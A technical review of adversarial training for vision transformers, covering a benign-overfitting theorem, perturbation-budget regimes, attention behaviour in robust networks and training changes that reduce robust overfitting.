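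| Component | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 4 × 384² | 589,824 |
| Feed-forward network | 8 × 384² | 1,179,648 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation, 512 channels, reduction ratio 16 | 2 × 512²/16 | 32,768 |
| 3 by 3 convolution, 512 channels in and out | 9 × 512² | 2,359,296 |

Two thirds of the parameters in the transformer block are therefore outside attention. A researcher could remove attention and keep the parameter count the same by having the feed-forward network expand each token to 2,304 numbers instead of 1,536. The block would still need another way to move information between tokens, such as the simple averaging in PoolFormer.

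The squeeze-and-excitation block adds only 1.4% as many parameters as the convolution has. Such blocks can make up a larger share of a whole network, because each one's parameter count grows with the square of the number of channels. In ResNet-50, the residual blocks in the last stage output 2,048 channels, so each of the three squeeze-and-excitation blocks there has about 524,000 parameters. Together, these three account for more than 60% of the 2.5 million parameters that squeeze-and-excitation adds to the network. In the 512-channel example, a control of almost the same size would be a convolution with seven extra output channels, which add 32,256 parameters.

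Parameter count is still an incomplete measure of what attention does. With 196 patches and a class token, each head in DeiT-S computes 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights per image. Storing one fixed pattern of this size would take 38,809 parameters, but attention computes a new pattern for each image from its query and key maps. Two networks with equal parameter counts can therefore differ in which functions they fit easily.

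In a standard design, changing the number of attention heads does not change the number of parameters. The *h* heads divide the layer's width *w* between them, so each uses queries and keys of *w*/*h* numbers. The query maps of all the heads together therefore have *h* × *w* × *w*/*h* = *w*² parameters, and the same is true of the key, value and output maps. For example, DeiT-S has six heads with 64 numbers each, and twelve heads with 32 numbers each would have the same number of parameters.

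What changes with the number of heads is how many relationships between tokens the layer can represent without confusing them. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studies a task with *m* possible items and *m*′ relationships, each of which links one item to another that it should attend to. Given any selection of the items, the layer must find all the links among them. If *D_K* is the combined length of the keys across all heads, and each token has *d*_model numbers, the layer needs at least about

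$$D_K \gtrsim \frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

When there are many more items than numbers in each token's vector, the vectors must overlap. This overlap causes false matches in a head that stores many relationships. Splitting the same *D_K* among more heads leaves fewer relationships in each, which reduces the false matches. Adler found that using more heads helped even when every item should attend to only one other, so the advantage doesn't come from attending to several items at once. It requires a nonlinear step, such as softmax, that stops the false matches in different heads from adding up. If the layer just added the heads' raw scores, the heads would be equivalent to one large head.

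Adler's experiments used single layers, including a transformer block with fixed GPT-2 token embeddings, without adversarial training. More heads could help a robust network represent relationships that hold across many images or memorise ones peculiar to a few. Adversarially training DeiT-S with three, six and twelve heads would help distinguish these possibilities, because the parameter count would stay the same. More heads would be useful if they raised robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint, but a source of overfitting if they mainly increased the drop in that accuracy afterwards.

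## What does adversarial training do to attention, and when is overfitting harmless?

Overfitting is benign when a network fits its training set almost perfectly and still has low test error. Under adversarial training, the term means that both the robust training loss and the robust test error are close to zero. Real image classifiers usually lose robustness as they memorise training images. But *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that a small attention model can overfit harmlessly if the data contain enough signal and the perturbation budget is small enough. The proof also tracks the attention weights during training, which gives predictions to compare with trained vision transformers.

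### One signal patch among noise patches

In the paper's data model, an image consists of *M* patches, each a list of *d* numbers. One patch contains the signal, which is μ₊ if the label is +1 and μ₋ if it is −1. The two signals have the same length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles to each other. All the other patches are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, at right angles to both signals. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the length of the signal with the typical length of a noise patch:

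$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt d}$$

The model is one softmax attention layer followed by a fixed output layer. If *a_ij* are the attention weights, *W_V* is the value matrix and *w_O* holds the fixed output weights, the model computes

$$f(X) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M\sum_{j=1}^M a_{ij}\,(x_j\cdot v), \qquad v = W_V w_O$$

and the sign of *f* is the predicted class. Training changes only the query, key and value matrices. The signal is always in the first patch, but the model can't exploit this because it ignores the order of the patches.

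The attacker may move each patch by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. Each training step uses the most harmful changes within this limit, and training stops when the robust training loss reaches a small target κ.

### Why memorised noise can be harmless

The initial weights are small, so all the attention scores are near zero and every patch gets a weight of about 1/*M*. The first updates move *v* towards the patches of images labelled +1 and away from those of images labelled −1. With *N* training images, each signal appears about *N*/2 times, but each noise patch appears only once. This gives the signal an advantage:

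$$\frac{\text{change in output from a signal patch}}{\text{change in output from one noise patch}} \approx \frac{(N/2)\,\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2 d} = \frac{N\cdot\text{SNR}^2}{2}$$

With 320 images and an SNR of 0.25, *N*·SNR² is 20, so the model learns the signal ten times as fast as it memorises any one noise patch, even though a noise patch is four times as long as the signal.

The model still memorises some of the noise, but this hardly affects new images. The dot product of a noise patch with itself is about σ²*d*, while its dot product with an independent noise patch is typically about σ²√*d*. With *d* = 1,024, a memorised patch therefore affects a new image about 1/32 as strongly as it affects the image it came from.

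An attacker can make memorised noise matter again. The attacker can push every patch directly against *v*, which lowers the output by ε‖*v*‖ when the attention weights stay fixed, and memorised noise makes *v* longer. In the early updates, the two parts of *v* compare roughly as follows:

$$\frac{\|\text{noise part of } v\|^2}{\|\text{signal part of } v\|^2} \approx \frac{2(M-1)}{N\cdot\text{SNR}^2}$$

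With two patches per image and *N*·SNR² = 1, the noise makes *v* about 1.7 times as long as the signal part alone. With *N*·SNR² = 20, it makes *v* only about 5% longer. Overfitting that is harmless on clean images can thus be harmful under attack. The paper cites a 2024 study by Hao and Zhang that found this in linear regression and in a regression model used to approximate wide networks. Overfitting raised the models' Lipschitz constants, and their error under attack rose too.

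### How values, queries and keys reinforce each other

Attention can improve on this start because the value matrix and the query and key matrices learn from each other. For an image labelled +1, *v* soon gives the signal patch a higher value than the average patch. Raising that patch's attention score then raises the output, so gradient descent changes the queries and keys to give it more attention. (For the other class, the signs are reversed.)

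The extra attention also speeds up the learning of *v*. With 16 patches and uniform attention, the signal gets one sixteenth of the weight in each update. As its share of attention grows, so does its weight in the update. This widens the gap between the signal's value and the average, which strengthens the next change to the queries and keys. As a result, the signal grows faster than the memorised noise.

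Adversarial training weakens this loop because altered patches no longer separate cleanly into signal and noise. The attacker can remove some of the true signal from the first patch and add some true or wrong signal to the others. In clean data, a signal patch and a noise patch have a dot product of zero. After the attack, their dot product can be as large as ε‖μ‖ + ε², plus a term that depends on the noise. Two altered copies of the same signal patch can have a dot product as low as (‖μ‖ − ε)², if ε is at most half of ‖μ‖.

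If ‖μ‖ is 1 and ε is 0.05, these extremes are about 0.05 between signal and noise and 0.90 between two copies of the signal. The signal still stands out, so learning goes much as it would without an attacker. If ε is 0.5, the first extreme rises to 0.75 and the second falls to 0.25. An update that raises the score of the signal patch may then raise the scores of noise patches too. According to the paper's analysis, the updates for signal and noise effectively cancel at moderate budgets, leaving the attention weights where they started.

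### Three ranges of the perturbation budget

The result depends on how the budget compares with ‖μ‖ and ‖μ‖/log *d_h*, where *d_h* is the dimension of the query and key vectors.

| | Small budget | Moderate budget | Very large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of ε | At most of order ‖μ‖/log d_h | Well above that, at most of order ‖μ‖ | ‖μ‖ or more |
| Attention | Learns to favour the signal | Stays near 1/M on every patch | Makes no difference |
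| N·SNR² that suffices | Order 1 | Order 1/κ | None |
| Training time | T | About M times T | Never succeeds |
| Robust test error | Close to zero | Close to zero | At least 25% |

With a moderate budget, the model is effectively linear. If every attention weight is 1/*M*, the output is *v* applied to the average patch. A linear model can still overfit harmlessly, but the theorem requires much more data. Suppose the SNR is 0.5 and the target loss κ is 0.01. Leaving out constants, *N*·SNR² must reach 1 with a small budget, which takes 4 images. With a moderate budget it must reach 100, which takes 400. Fitting the training set more closely then requires more images, which is not the case with a small budget.

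A rough argument shows where the logarithm may come from. For the other patches to get only about 1/*d_h* of the attention, the signal's score must exceed theirs by about log *d_h*. An attacker who changes a patch by the fraction ε/‖μ‖ of the signal's length can change this gap by about the same fraction, or (ε/‖μ‖) log *d_h*. This change stays below about 1 as long as ε is below ‖μ‖/log *d_h*. In that range, by one of the paper's lemmas, the largest value an attacker can give an attention weight is at most about 1.36 times the smallest.

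Doubling *d_h* from 512 to 1,024 lowers the threshold by only a tenth. The threshold is also quite close to ‖μ‖ at practical sizes. In DeiT-S, where queries and keys have 64 numbers each, ‖μ‖/log *d_h* is 0.24‖μ‖. The proof separates small from moderate budgets by letting *d_h* grow without limit, so in a real network the change from one to the other could be gradual.

The paper advises practitioners to keep ε in the small range, but ε is supposed to describe what an attacker can do, so they can't choose it freely. A model that trains well at a smaller ε may still fail against the original threat.

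### How much robustness the bound promises

With a small or moderate budget, the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\text{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right)$$

where *C* is an unspecified constant. Since *d*·SNR² equals ‖μ‖²/σ², the exponent is *C* times (‖μ‖ − ε)²/σ². The bound therefore treats the attack as shortening the signal by ε, and then limits the chance that random noise outweighs what is left.

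At ε = 0.05‖μ‖, the exponent is 0.95², or about 90%, of its size without an attack. At ε = 0.5‖μ‖, it is only 25%. If the bound on clean error is *e*^(−20), or about 2 in a billion, the bound on robust error is about 14 in a billion at the smaller ε. At the larger ε it is 0.7%, which is still low despite being several million times the clean bound.

However, the bound can't hold all the way up to ε = ‖μ‖. An attacker can move both signals to the point halfway between them, at a distance of

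$$\left\|\mu_+ - \frac{\mu_+ + \mu_-}{2}\right\| = \frac{\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|}{2} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71\,\|\mu\|$$

At this budget, an attacker can make an image labelled +1 identical to one labelled −1 with the same noise. Any classifier then gets at least one of them wrong, so its robust error is at least 50%. But at ε = 0.8‖μ‖, the formula would give an error near zero if *d*·SNR² were large enough. The theorem avoids a contradiction because it limits ε only to the order of ‖μ‖, with an unspecified constant that must keep ε below 0.71‖μ‖. The same argument strengthens the paper's own lower bound, an error of at least 25% once ε reaches ‖μ‖.

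For a model with uniform attention, the highest budget it can resist is lower still and depends on the number of patches. The signal is in one patch out of *M*, but the attacker can move all of them. With *v* in its best direction, μ₊ − μ₋, and random noise left aside, the signal adds ‖μ‖²/*M* to the output and the attack removes √2 ε‖μ‖. The model therefore resists the attack only if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt 2\,M}$$

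This limit is 0.35‖μ‖ for two patches, 0.044‖μ‖ for 16 and 0.0036‖μ‖ for 196. The theorem treats the number of patches, *M*, as a constant, so its hidden constants can absorb this dependence, but it matters a lot in practice. With 16 patches and *d_h* = 128, the moderate range would start near 0.21‖μ‖ if the hidden constant were 1, far above the 0.044‖μ‖ that uniform attention can resist. Benign overfitting with near-uniform attention may therefore need very few patches, or a signal that appears in many of them.

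### Experiments on synthetic data and images

The closest test of the three ranges used 25 training images with two patches each, an SNR of 16 and *d_h* = 512. It tracked attention entropy, −∑ *a* log *a*, which is zero when one patch gets all the attention and highest when the weights are equal.

| ε/‖μ‖ | Attention entropy | Robust training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Fell almost to zero | Fell towards zero, fastest |
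| 0.1 | Stayed high | Fell towards zero, more slowly |
| 0.5 | – | Did not fall |

The first two rows match the predictions for small and moderate budgets. In these rows, the threshold lies between 0.02‖μ‖ and 0.1‖μ‖, a little below ‖μ‖/log *d_h*, which is 0.16‖μ‖ here. The value matrix grew most at 0.1‖μ‖, as expected if it had to learn the task without help from attention.

The paper links the failure at 0.5 to its theorem about very large budgets, but that theorem applies only from ε = ‖μ‖ upward. The limit for uniform attention, which is 0.35‖μ‖ with two patches, is a better explanation. Above that limit, no choice of *v* can bring the robust training loss below log 2, roughly its initial value, while attention stays uniform. A model with all its attention on the signal could in principle withstand larger perturbations, but training never produced one.

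The main synthetic experiment used images of 16 patches with 1,024 numbers each, 2 to 22 training images, SNRs from 0.16 to 16 and a perturbation budget of 0.05‖μ‖. A boundary of roughly the predicted form, *N*·SNR² = constant, separated high from low accuracy on 100 test images. The model must have learned to attend more to the signal wherever robust accuracy was high, because uniform attention over 16 patches resists perturbations only up to 0.044‖μ‖, less than the budget.

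Training loss fell whether or not robust accuracy improved. With 22 training images, robust accuracy rose during training only when the SNR was high. With the SNR fixed at 12, it rose only when there were enough images. The second result doesn't follow from *N*·SNR² alone, since this is already 288 with two images. A more likely reason is that very small training sets may contain too few examples of one class. With two images, there is an even chance that both have the same label. The theorem also separately requires *N* to be large enough.

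In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the researchers scaled every image to the same length and added Gaussian noise to vary the SNR. Clean and robust accuracy rose with more images and less noise, under PGD and Auto-PGD. With ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks combined on MNIST and CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was lower, but the pattern was the same.

These results are weak evidence about attention, because almost any classifier improves with more data and less noise. The calculation that produced *N*·SNR² above also didn't depend on attention. The overfitting was less clearly benign on photographs. The researchers marked the region of high accuracy with a cutoff of 93% on MNIST but 65% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on Tiny ImageNet, so the marked region could include test errors as high as 35% on CIFAR-10.

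The last experiment used ViT-Base, a full-size vision transformer with ordinary pre-training. The researchers froze everything except the query, key and value matrices of the last attention layer, trained those matrices against five-step PGD, and saw the same pattern. Freezing the rest of the model makes it resemble the theory, where a fixed encoder supplies the patches, but it also prevents the early layers from adapting.

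### What the simplified model leaves out

In the data model, every label is correct and every image contains a full-strength copy of its class's signal, so overfitting can only mean memorising irrelevant noise. In practice, the best supported explanation for robust overfitting is that networks memorise labels that the attack has made misleading, so the theorem's setting excludes the most likely cause of harm.

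The proof also assumes enormous vectors. With 22 images, a target loss of 0.01 and an SNR of 1, its conditions require *d_h* to be at least about 5 million and *d* at least about 20 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The main synthetic experiment used a *d_h* of 128 and a *d* of 1,024. The agreement between theory and experiment suggests that the conditions are stricter than necessary, but the proof doesn't cover the models in the experiments.

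The theorem also guarantees a low robust test error only at the moment when the training loss reaches κ. A network can perform best at that point and then get worse with more training, as the CIFAR-10 networks of Rice and colleagues did, so the theorem doesn't rule out a best-to-last drop.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that a model can resist attacks without losing accuracy on unaltered inputs, but only for synthetic data in which one feature decides the class and the attacker is too weak to hide it. The lay summary presents this result as if it also held for normal photos. In photos, many features of different strengths predict the class, and adversarial training may have to give up the weaker ones, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

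### Attention maps in trained networks

Adversarially trained vision transformers don't have uniform attention, at least in their last layers. Croce and Hein compared the class token's attention in ordinary and adversarially trained versions of DeiT-S. In the ordinary version, most heads focused on a few scattered patches and resembled each other. In the version trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, the heads focused on different parts of the object. They found the same difference in XCiT-S.

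They also mapped the lengths of the keys in XCiT-S, which tend to be longer in important parts of the image. The ordinary network also had long keys at random positions, but the adversarially trained one did not, so its maps looked denoised.

This evidence is visual and covers few images. The ordinary and robust networks also came from different sources with different training recipes, so adversarial training may not be the only reason for the contrast. The change is also not specific to attention. Croce and Hein measured how much damage an adversarial patch could do at each position, and found that the most harmful positions in the robust networks were on class-specific parts of the object, in both ResNet-50 and the transformers. Adversarial training seems to make both kinds of network depend more on the object, which is visible in a transformer's attention maps.

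Attention can focus on the object and still be less sparse than ordinary attention. *PatchGuard* (2025) studied a vision transformer that looks for defects in images, and counted how many other tokens each token attends to in the last layer. Each token attended to more tokens on average after adversarial training than after ordinary training. In both versions, accuracy under PGD fell less on images with more widely spread attention. *PatchGuard* argues that an attacker needs only a small change when attention rests on a few tokens, but a correlation across images doesn't establish that spreading attention would make a network robust.

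Spreading attention, like smoothing it, does little to protect against small changes to the whole image. If the attacker pushes all the patches in the same direction, their average moves as far as each patch does, which is why uniform attention did so badly in the calculation above.

### The residual path and the early layers

*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (CVPR 2026) confirms that the class attention maps of adversarially trained vision transformers highlight meaningful parts of objects. It also uses a method called gradient path masking to trace where an attacker gets useful information.

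A transformer block adds the output of attention to its input tokens, so each token also bypasses attention along the residual path. The study finds that this path is a major bottleneck that gives the attacker useful information. This fits Lovisotto and colleagues' finding that the gradient through the attention weights is comparatively weak, so an attacker has to rely on more direct routes.

The model in the benign overfitting proof has no residual path, and adding one could make it less robust. Suppose attention puts all its weight on the signal patch, and the residual path adds the plain average of the patches, read out by the same *v*. The signal now contributes (1 + 1/*M*)‖μ‖², but the attack acts through both paths and removes 2√2 ε‖μ‖. With 16 patches, the largest budget the model can resist falls from 0.71‖μ‖ to about 0.38‖μ‖, because the residual path carries the attack at full strength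 but only a sixteenth of the signal. A trained network could reduce the damage by making the attention path stronger than the residual one, so the calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't predict its size.

The study also found that early layers in adversarially trained vision transformers rely more on relations between distant patches than on those between neighbouring ones. Convolution is built to favour nearby relations, so the study suggests that adversarial training may fundamentally conflict with hybrid designs that add convolution-like assumptions to a transformer.

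Earlier comparisons only partly support this. Among the hybrids Liu and colleagues tested, CvT did badly but CoAtNet did well. XCiT-S, which contains convolutions, was more robust than DeiT-S to the attack used in training. These networks also differed in their training, so the comparisons can't refute a claim about early layers, but they do show that hybrids can be robust.

The study proposes a two-stage form of adversarial training meant to ease this conflict, and reports better robustness and generalisation across several vision transformer designs and training methods. If the gain comes from how the scheme treats early layers, it should be larger in hybrids than in plain transformers, and the early layers should become measurably more global. Higher final accuracy alone could have other causes, such as longer training.

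The image-and-caption model CLIP provides more evidence about early layers. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with versions that had undergone adversarial fine-tuning, which is adversarial training that starts from a finished model. They replaced parts of ordinary CLIP with the corresponding parts of a robust version, starting from the input, and tested each mixture with AutoAttack at 4/255. On a set of object photographs, replacing only the embedding layer raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%, close to the final level.

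In the robust version of CLIP, the first attention block had become almost insensitive to the image. Nie and colleagues compared the block's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.95 in the robust version and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. In the robust version, this block attended mostly to featureless areas, often in the background.

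They then put a similar fixed response into the first block of ordinary CLIP and blurred its input slightly, which made the model more robust without any training. The insensitivity therefore seems to contribute to robustness, though the blur contributes too.

Overfitting did its harm in the later layers. The robust CLIP had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and when Nie and colleagues tested the mixtures on photographs of flowers, both clean and robust accuracy gradually fell as they replaced more layers. Failing to transfer to another dataset is different from losing robust accuracy during training, but it still suggests that fine-tuning fitted the deeper layers too closely to ImageNet. The ViT-Base experiment in the benign overfitting paper trained only the last attention layer, so it didn't include the changes to early layers that mattered most in CLIP.

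### Do trained networks contradict the near-uniform regime?

The attention maps in the last layers most resemble what the theory predicts for small budgets, where attention learns to find the signal. They would contradict its prediction for moderate budgets only if the networks had trained with a budget the theory counts as moderate. Whether they did depends on how strong the signal is in photographs, which nobody has measured.

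By a rough estimate, the usual ImageNet budget is near the boundary. A 16 by 16 colour patch has 768 numbers, so an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 4/255 can move it by a Euclidean distance ε of up to √768 × 4/255, or about 0.43. If a pattern that identifies the class shifts each number by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, its length ‖μ‖ is about 5.5, and ε/‖μ‖ is about 0.08. In the two-patch experiment, attention focused on the signal at a ratio of 0.02 and stayed uniform at 0.1.

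A fainter pattern, with shifts of 0.02, would give a ratio of about 0.8, which is more than any classifier can resist in the synthetic data. The same budget can therefore be small for some features and far too large for others. Adversarial training might then teach attention to find the high-contrast parts of an object and stop using faint textures, which would fit the object-centred maps.

The estimate compares pixels, but attention in the last block works on features that earlier layers have already changed. If those layers filter out part of the attack, as they seem to do in CLIP, the effective budget in the last block is smaller. Attention there can then learn the signal even if the original budget would have been moderate for a single layer.

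Attention in the early layers of the CVPR study could be near-uniform or focused on a few distant patches, because either would count as global. A patch in a 14 by 14 grid has at most 8 neighbours, so with uniform attention about 95% of its attention would go to more distant patches. In CLIP's first block, attention was insensitive to the image but focused, so it was not in the near-uniform regime.

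An attention layer becomes linear if its attention weights are the same for every image, even if they aren't uniform. The theory predicts uniform weights only because its training starts with them. Robust CLIP started from a pre-trained model whose attention was already uneven, so fine-tuning could make the first block's attention insensitive to the image without making it uniform.

Measuring attention entropy layer by layer would help settle whether adversarial training keeps attention uniform. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) took this measurement in ViT-B/16 in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, but they fine-tuned the model on ordinary blur and noise instead of worst-case attacks. Corrupted images made attention more concentrated in the first layers and more spread out in later ones than clean images did. Fine-tuning on blur reduced this later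 spread, while fine-tuning on noise changed the later layers little. Training on blur didn't improve accuracy on noisy images, nor did training on noise improve accuracy on blurred ones. Random corruption isn't chosen to work against what the model has learned, as an attack is, so these results can't settle whether adversarial training has this effect.

A direct test would be to train the same vision transformer from small random weights at ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and measure the attention entropy in every layer. With 197 tokens, uniform attention has an entropy of log 197, or about 5.3. The theory predicts that above some budget, entropy should stay near this value while the robust training loss still falls. If attention remains centred on the object up to the budget where training fails, the near-uniform regime is probably a product of the simplified model.

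## Which training changes reduce overfitting in vision transformers?

A training change that reduces overfitting helps identify the cause if it alters only one thing. Early stopping and synthetic data also help convolutional networks, so we can learn little from them about transformers in particular. The changes below are more targeted, and only a few of them involve attention.

| Training change | Suspected cause | Does it act on attention? |
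|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and gradient clipping | Failure to fit the training images | No |
| Dropping attention gradients early on | Training attacks too strong at first | Yes, but only while crafting attacks |
| Masking perturbations early on | Training attacks too strong at first | No |
| Lighter augmentation | Training attacks too weak | No |
| Dropping patches that get little attention | Unstable single-step training | Yes, attention selects the patches |
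| Sharpness-aware updates to a few layers | Sharp minima | Only if those layers contain attention |
| Anchoring to a pre-trained model | Loss of what pre-training taught | No |

Most of the evidence is final robust test accuracy, which can rise either because a network overfits less or because it learns training data it previously failed to fit.

### Pre-training and gradient clipping

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, trained transformers on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, using ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. ViT-B trained from random weights had only about 30% robust accuracy on its training images, so it was underfitting. Starting instead from weights learned in ordinary ImageNet training raised its robust test accuracy by about 20 points. Pre-training on 14 million images rather than 1.2 million brought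 no further gain.

A shortage of training images explains part of the overfitting. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 from random weights and got 39.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding synthetic images raised this to 47.9%, and adversarial pre-training on ImageNet raised it to 56.1%. Synthetic images therefore closed about half of the 16.6-point gap, and better starting weights may account for the rest.

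Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit before it is used to update the weights. Mo and colleagues found that without clipping, ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes, because the gradient exploded at the start of training. With clipping, the two models reached 48.3% and 47.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Swin-B trained successfully either way, and clipping had almost no effect on convolutional networks. Poor robustness in a transformer trained without clipping could therefore come from failed optimisation rather than from attention.

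Doubling the training time from 40 to 80 epochs didn't make ViT-B or Swin-B more robust, and may have made them slightly less so. Both schedules cut the learning rate only in the last five epochs or so. Since robust overfitting in convolutional networks usually sets in after the first cut, cutting it so late works much like early stopping.

### Gentler attacks at the start

Mo and colleagues also proposed two changes to the training attack. The first, attention random dropping, changes how the gradient passes back through a transformer block. If *z* is the block's input, *A* its attention and *f* the rest of the block, the gradient becomes

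$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z'}\left(u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + 1\right), \qquad z' = A(z) + z$$

Ordinary backpropagation has *u* = 1. Random dropping sets *u* to 0 with probability *p*. When *u* is 0, the attack can use only the residual path around attention, though the network still uses attention throughout. *p* falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 5 to 20 epochs, so the attack starts weak and reaches full strength.

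The second change, perturbation random masking, removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. The share of patches chosen also falls from 1 to 0. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for four networks, including ConViT-B, whose attention starts out behaving like convolution.

| Network | Neither | Attention gradients dropped | Perturbations masked | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
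| DeiT-Ti | 43.6% | 45.5% | 45.7% | 46.0% |
| ViT-B | 49.1% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Swin-B | 46.9% | 44.4% | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| ConViT-B | 34.2% | 49.2% | 49.3% | 49.3% |

Masking does at least as well as dropping attention gradients on all four, although it doesn't modify attention. Combining the two adds little to masking alone. The gains therefore most likely come from the gentler start to training that both provide. ConViT-B's 15-point gain also doesn't come mainly from reduced overfitting, because its clean accuracy without these changes was only 61.5%.

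The smaller gains are less certain. For each network and method, Mo and colleagues chose the best of four lengths for the gentle phase, while ordinary adversarial training had no such setting to tune. This extra tuning could account for some of a gain of about a point.

Debenedetti and colleagues got a similar benefit by raising the perturbation budget gradually. On 100 ImageNet classes, increasing the budget over 20 epochs raised a small XCiT's accuracy under the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD from 30.5% to 34.9%. Since this method doesn't modify the attention gradients, the result supports the gentle start as the explanation for the benefit.

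### Why heavy augmentation can weaken robust training

Vision transformers lack built-in assumptions about images, so engineers usually compensate by training them with heavy augmentation. The standard recipe mixes images with MixUp and CutMix, distorts them at random with RandAugment, and blanks out a rectangle with Random Erasing. Debenedetti and colleagues changed this recipe one step at a time while training XCiT-S12 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

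| Recipe, with changes added in turn | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 28.7% |
| Gradual increase in the budget | 72.0% | 29.4% |
| Light augmentation | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Ten times more weight decay | 72.3% | 41.8% |

Lighter augmentation contributed 9.4 of the 13.1 points. If memorised images had been the main problem, removing augmentation should have lowered robust accuracy. The gain from weight decay, which keeps weights small, suggests that some regularisation still helped.

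Their main explanation is that heavy augmentation makes cheap training attacks less effective. These networks trained against a single-step attack, so Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss after *k* attack steps with the loss after 200:

$$d_k = \frac{L_k - L_{200}}{L_{200}}$$

A value of −0.1 means the single-step attack reaches 90% of the strong attack's loss. Throughout training, single-step attacks came much closer to the strong attack's loss on the network trained with the light recipe than on the one trained with heavy augmentation. The heavily augmented network was therefore trained on weak adversarial examples and did worse against strong attacks at test time.

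The two networks also differed in weight decay, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. Training the heavily augmented network against ten-step attacks would be a better test. If weak attacks are the cause, most of the gap should close. Debenedetti and colleagues also suggest that fitting distorted images uses capacity that the network needs for robustness, in which case stronger attacks would not help.

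The light recipe's benefit doesn't depend on attention. ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, collapsed to 0.08% accuracy with the standard recipe but reached 44.4% with the light one. DeiT-S rose from 32.7% to 37.9%, and PoolFormer, which also lacks attention, rose only from 34.1% to 34.7%. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the checkpoint that had the best accuracy under FGSM during training, so these figures measure peak robustness, not the drop from the best checkpoint to the last.

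Mo and colleagues seem to disagree, because MixUp and CutMix made their ViT-B more robust on CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-10 has far fewer training images than ImageNet, so memorisation is a greater risk, and their ten-step attack is harder to weaken. Both groups found that RandAugment did harm. In Debenedetti and colleagues' test on 100 classes, RandAugment alone lowered robustness by 1.6 points, MixUp and CutMix together lowered it by 1.0, and all four augmentations lowered it by 3.8.

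### Dropping patches by attention

Transformers can process any number of tokens, so a trainer can save computation by discarding some. In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022) used attention to choose which tokens to discard. After each attention layer, their method adds up the attention each token receives from all the others, across all heads, and drops the tokens with the lowest totals.

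With *p* tokens of *d* numbers each, a transformer block takes roughly

$$12\,p\,d^2 + 2\,p^2 d$$

multiplications. In ViT-Base, where *d* is 768 and *p* is about 200, the second term is only about 4% of the total, so the cost is almost proportional to the number of tokens. Dropping a tenth of them in each of the 12 layers leaves an average of 60% and saves about 40% of the computation. At test time, the network uses every patch.

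Wu and colleagues trained on ImageNet with a single-step attack from a random start. The table shows accuracy under 100-step PGD with a budget of 2/255.

| Network | Parameters | No patches dropped | Random patches dropped | Least-attended patches dropped | Training time, none to least-attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.1 million | 48.3% | 31.2% | 48.5% | 20 to 13 hours |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 50.1% | 36.8% | 51.1% | 86 to 56 hours |
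| CaiT-XXS24 | 12.0 million | 54.3% | 39.5% | 54.1% | 32 to 23 hours |
| CaiT-S36 | 68.2 million | 52.8% | 51.0% | 53.5% | 76 to 53 hours |
| LeViT-384 | 39.0 million | 46.1% | 33.3% | 48.6% | 28 to 22 hours |

Choosing patches by attention cut the time on ViT-Base by about a third with no loss of robustness. The 1.0-point gain is less certain, because results from single runs can evidently vary by almost as much. In a separate test of dropping rates, Wu and colleagues got 49.3% for the same network with no patches dropped, 0.8 points below the figure in the table.

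The advantage over random dropping is much larger, but the two methods differ in when they remove patches as well as which ones they remove. Random dropping removed 40% of the patches before the first layer, whereas the attention-guided version removed them gradually, so its first layers processed the whole image. Dropping random patches gradually would show how much the attention scores contribute.

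Randomly dropping patches made single-step training more stable. In three runs that kept every patch, training was erratic and accuracy sometimes fell to zero, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. Random dropping prevented this, as did randomly switching off outputs of the attention layer, but both methods can result in lower final robust accuracy than a successful run without them.

### Sharpness-aware updates to a few layers

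Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, tried to flatten sharp minima in only the layers they considered most prone to overfitting. They define a layer's sharpness as the largest rise in the adversarial loss when its weights *w_i* move by a distance of up to ρ and all other layers stay fixed. A straight-line approximation gives the score they use:

$$\gamma_i = \sum_x \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \rho}\left[L(w_i+\Delta,x) - L(w_i,x)\right] \approx \rho \sum_x \left\|\nabla_{w_i} L(w_i,x)\right\|$$

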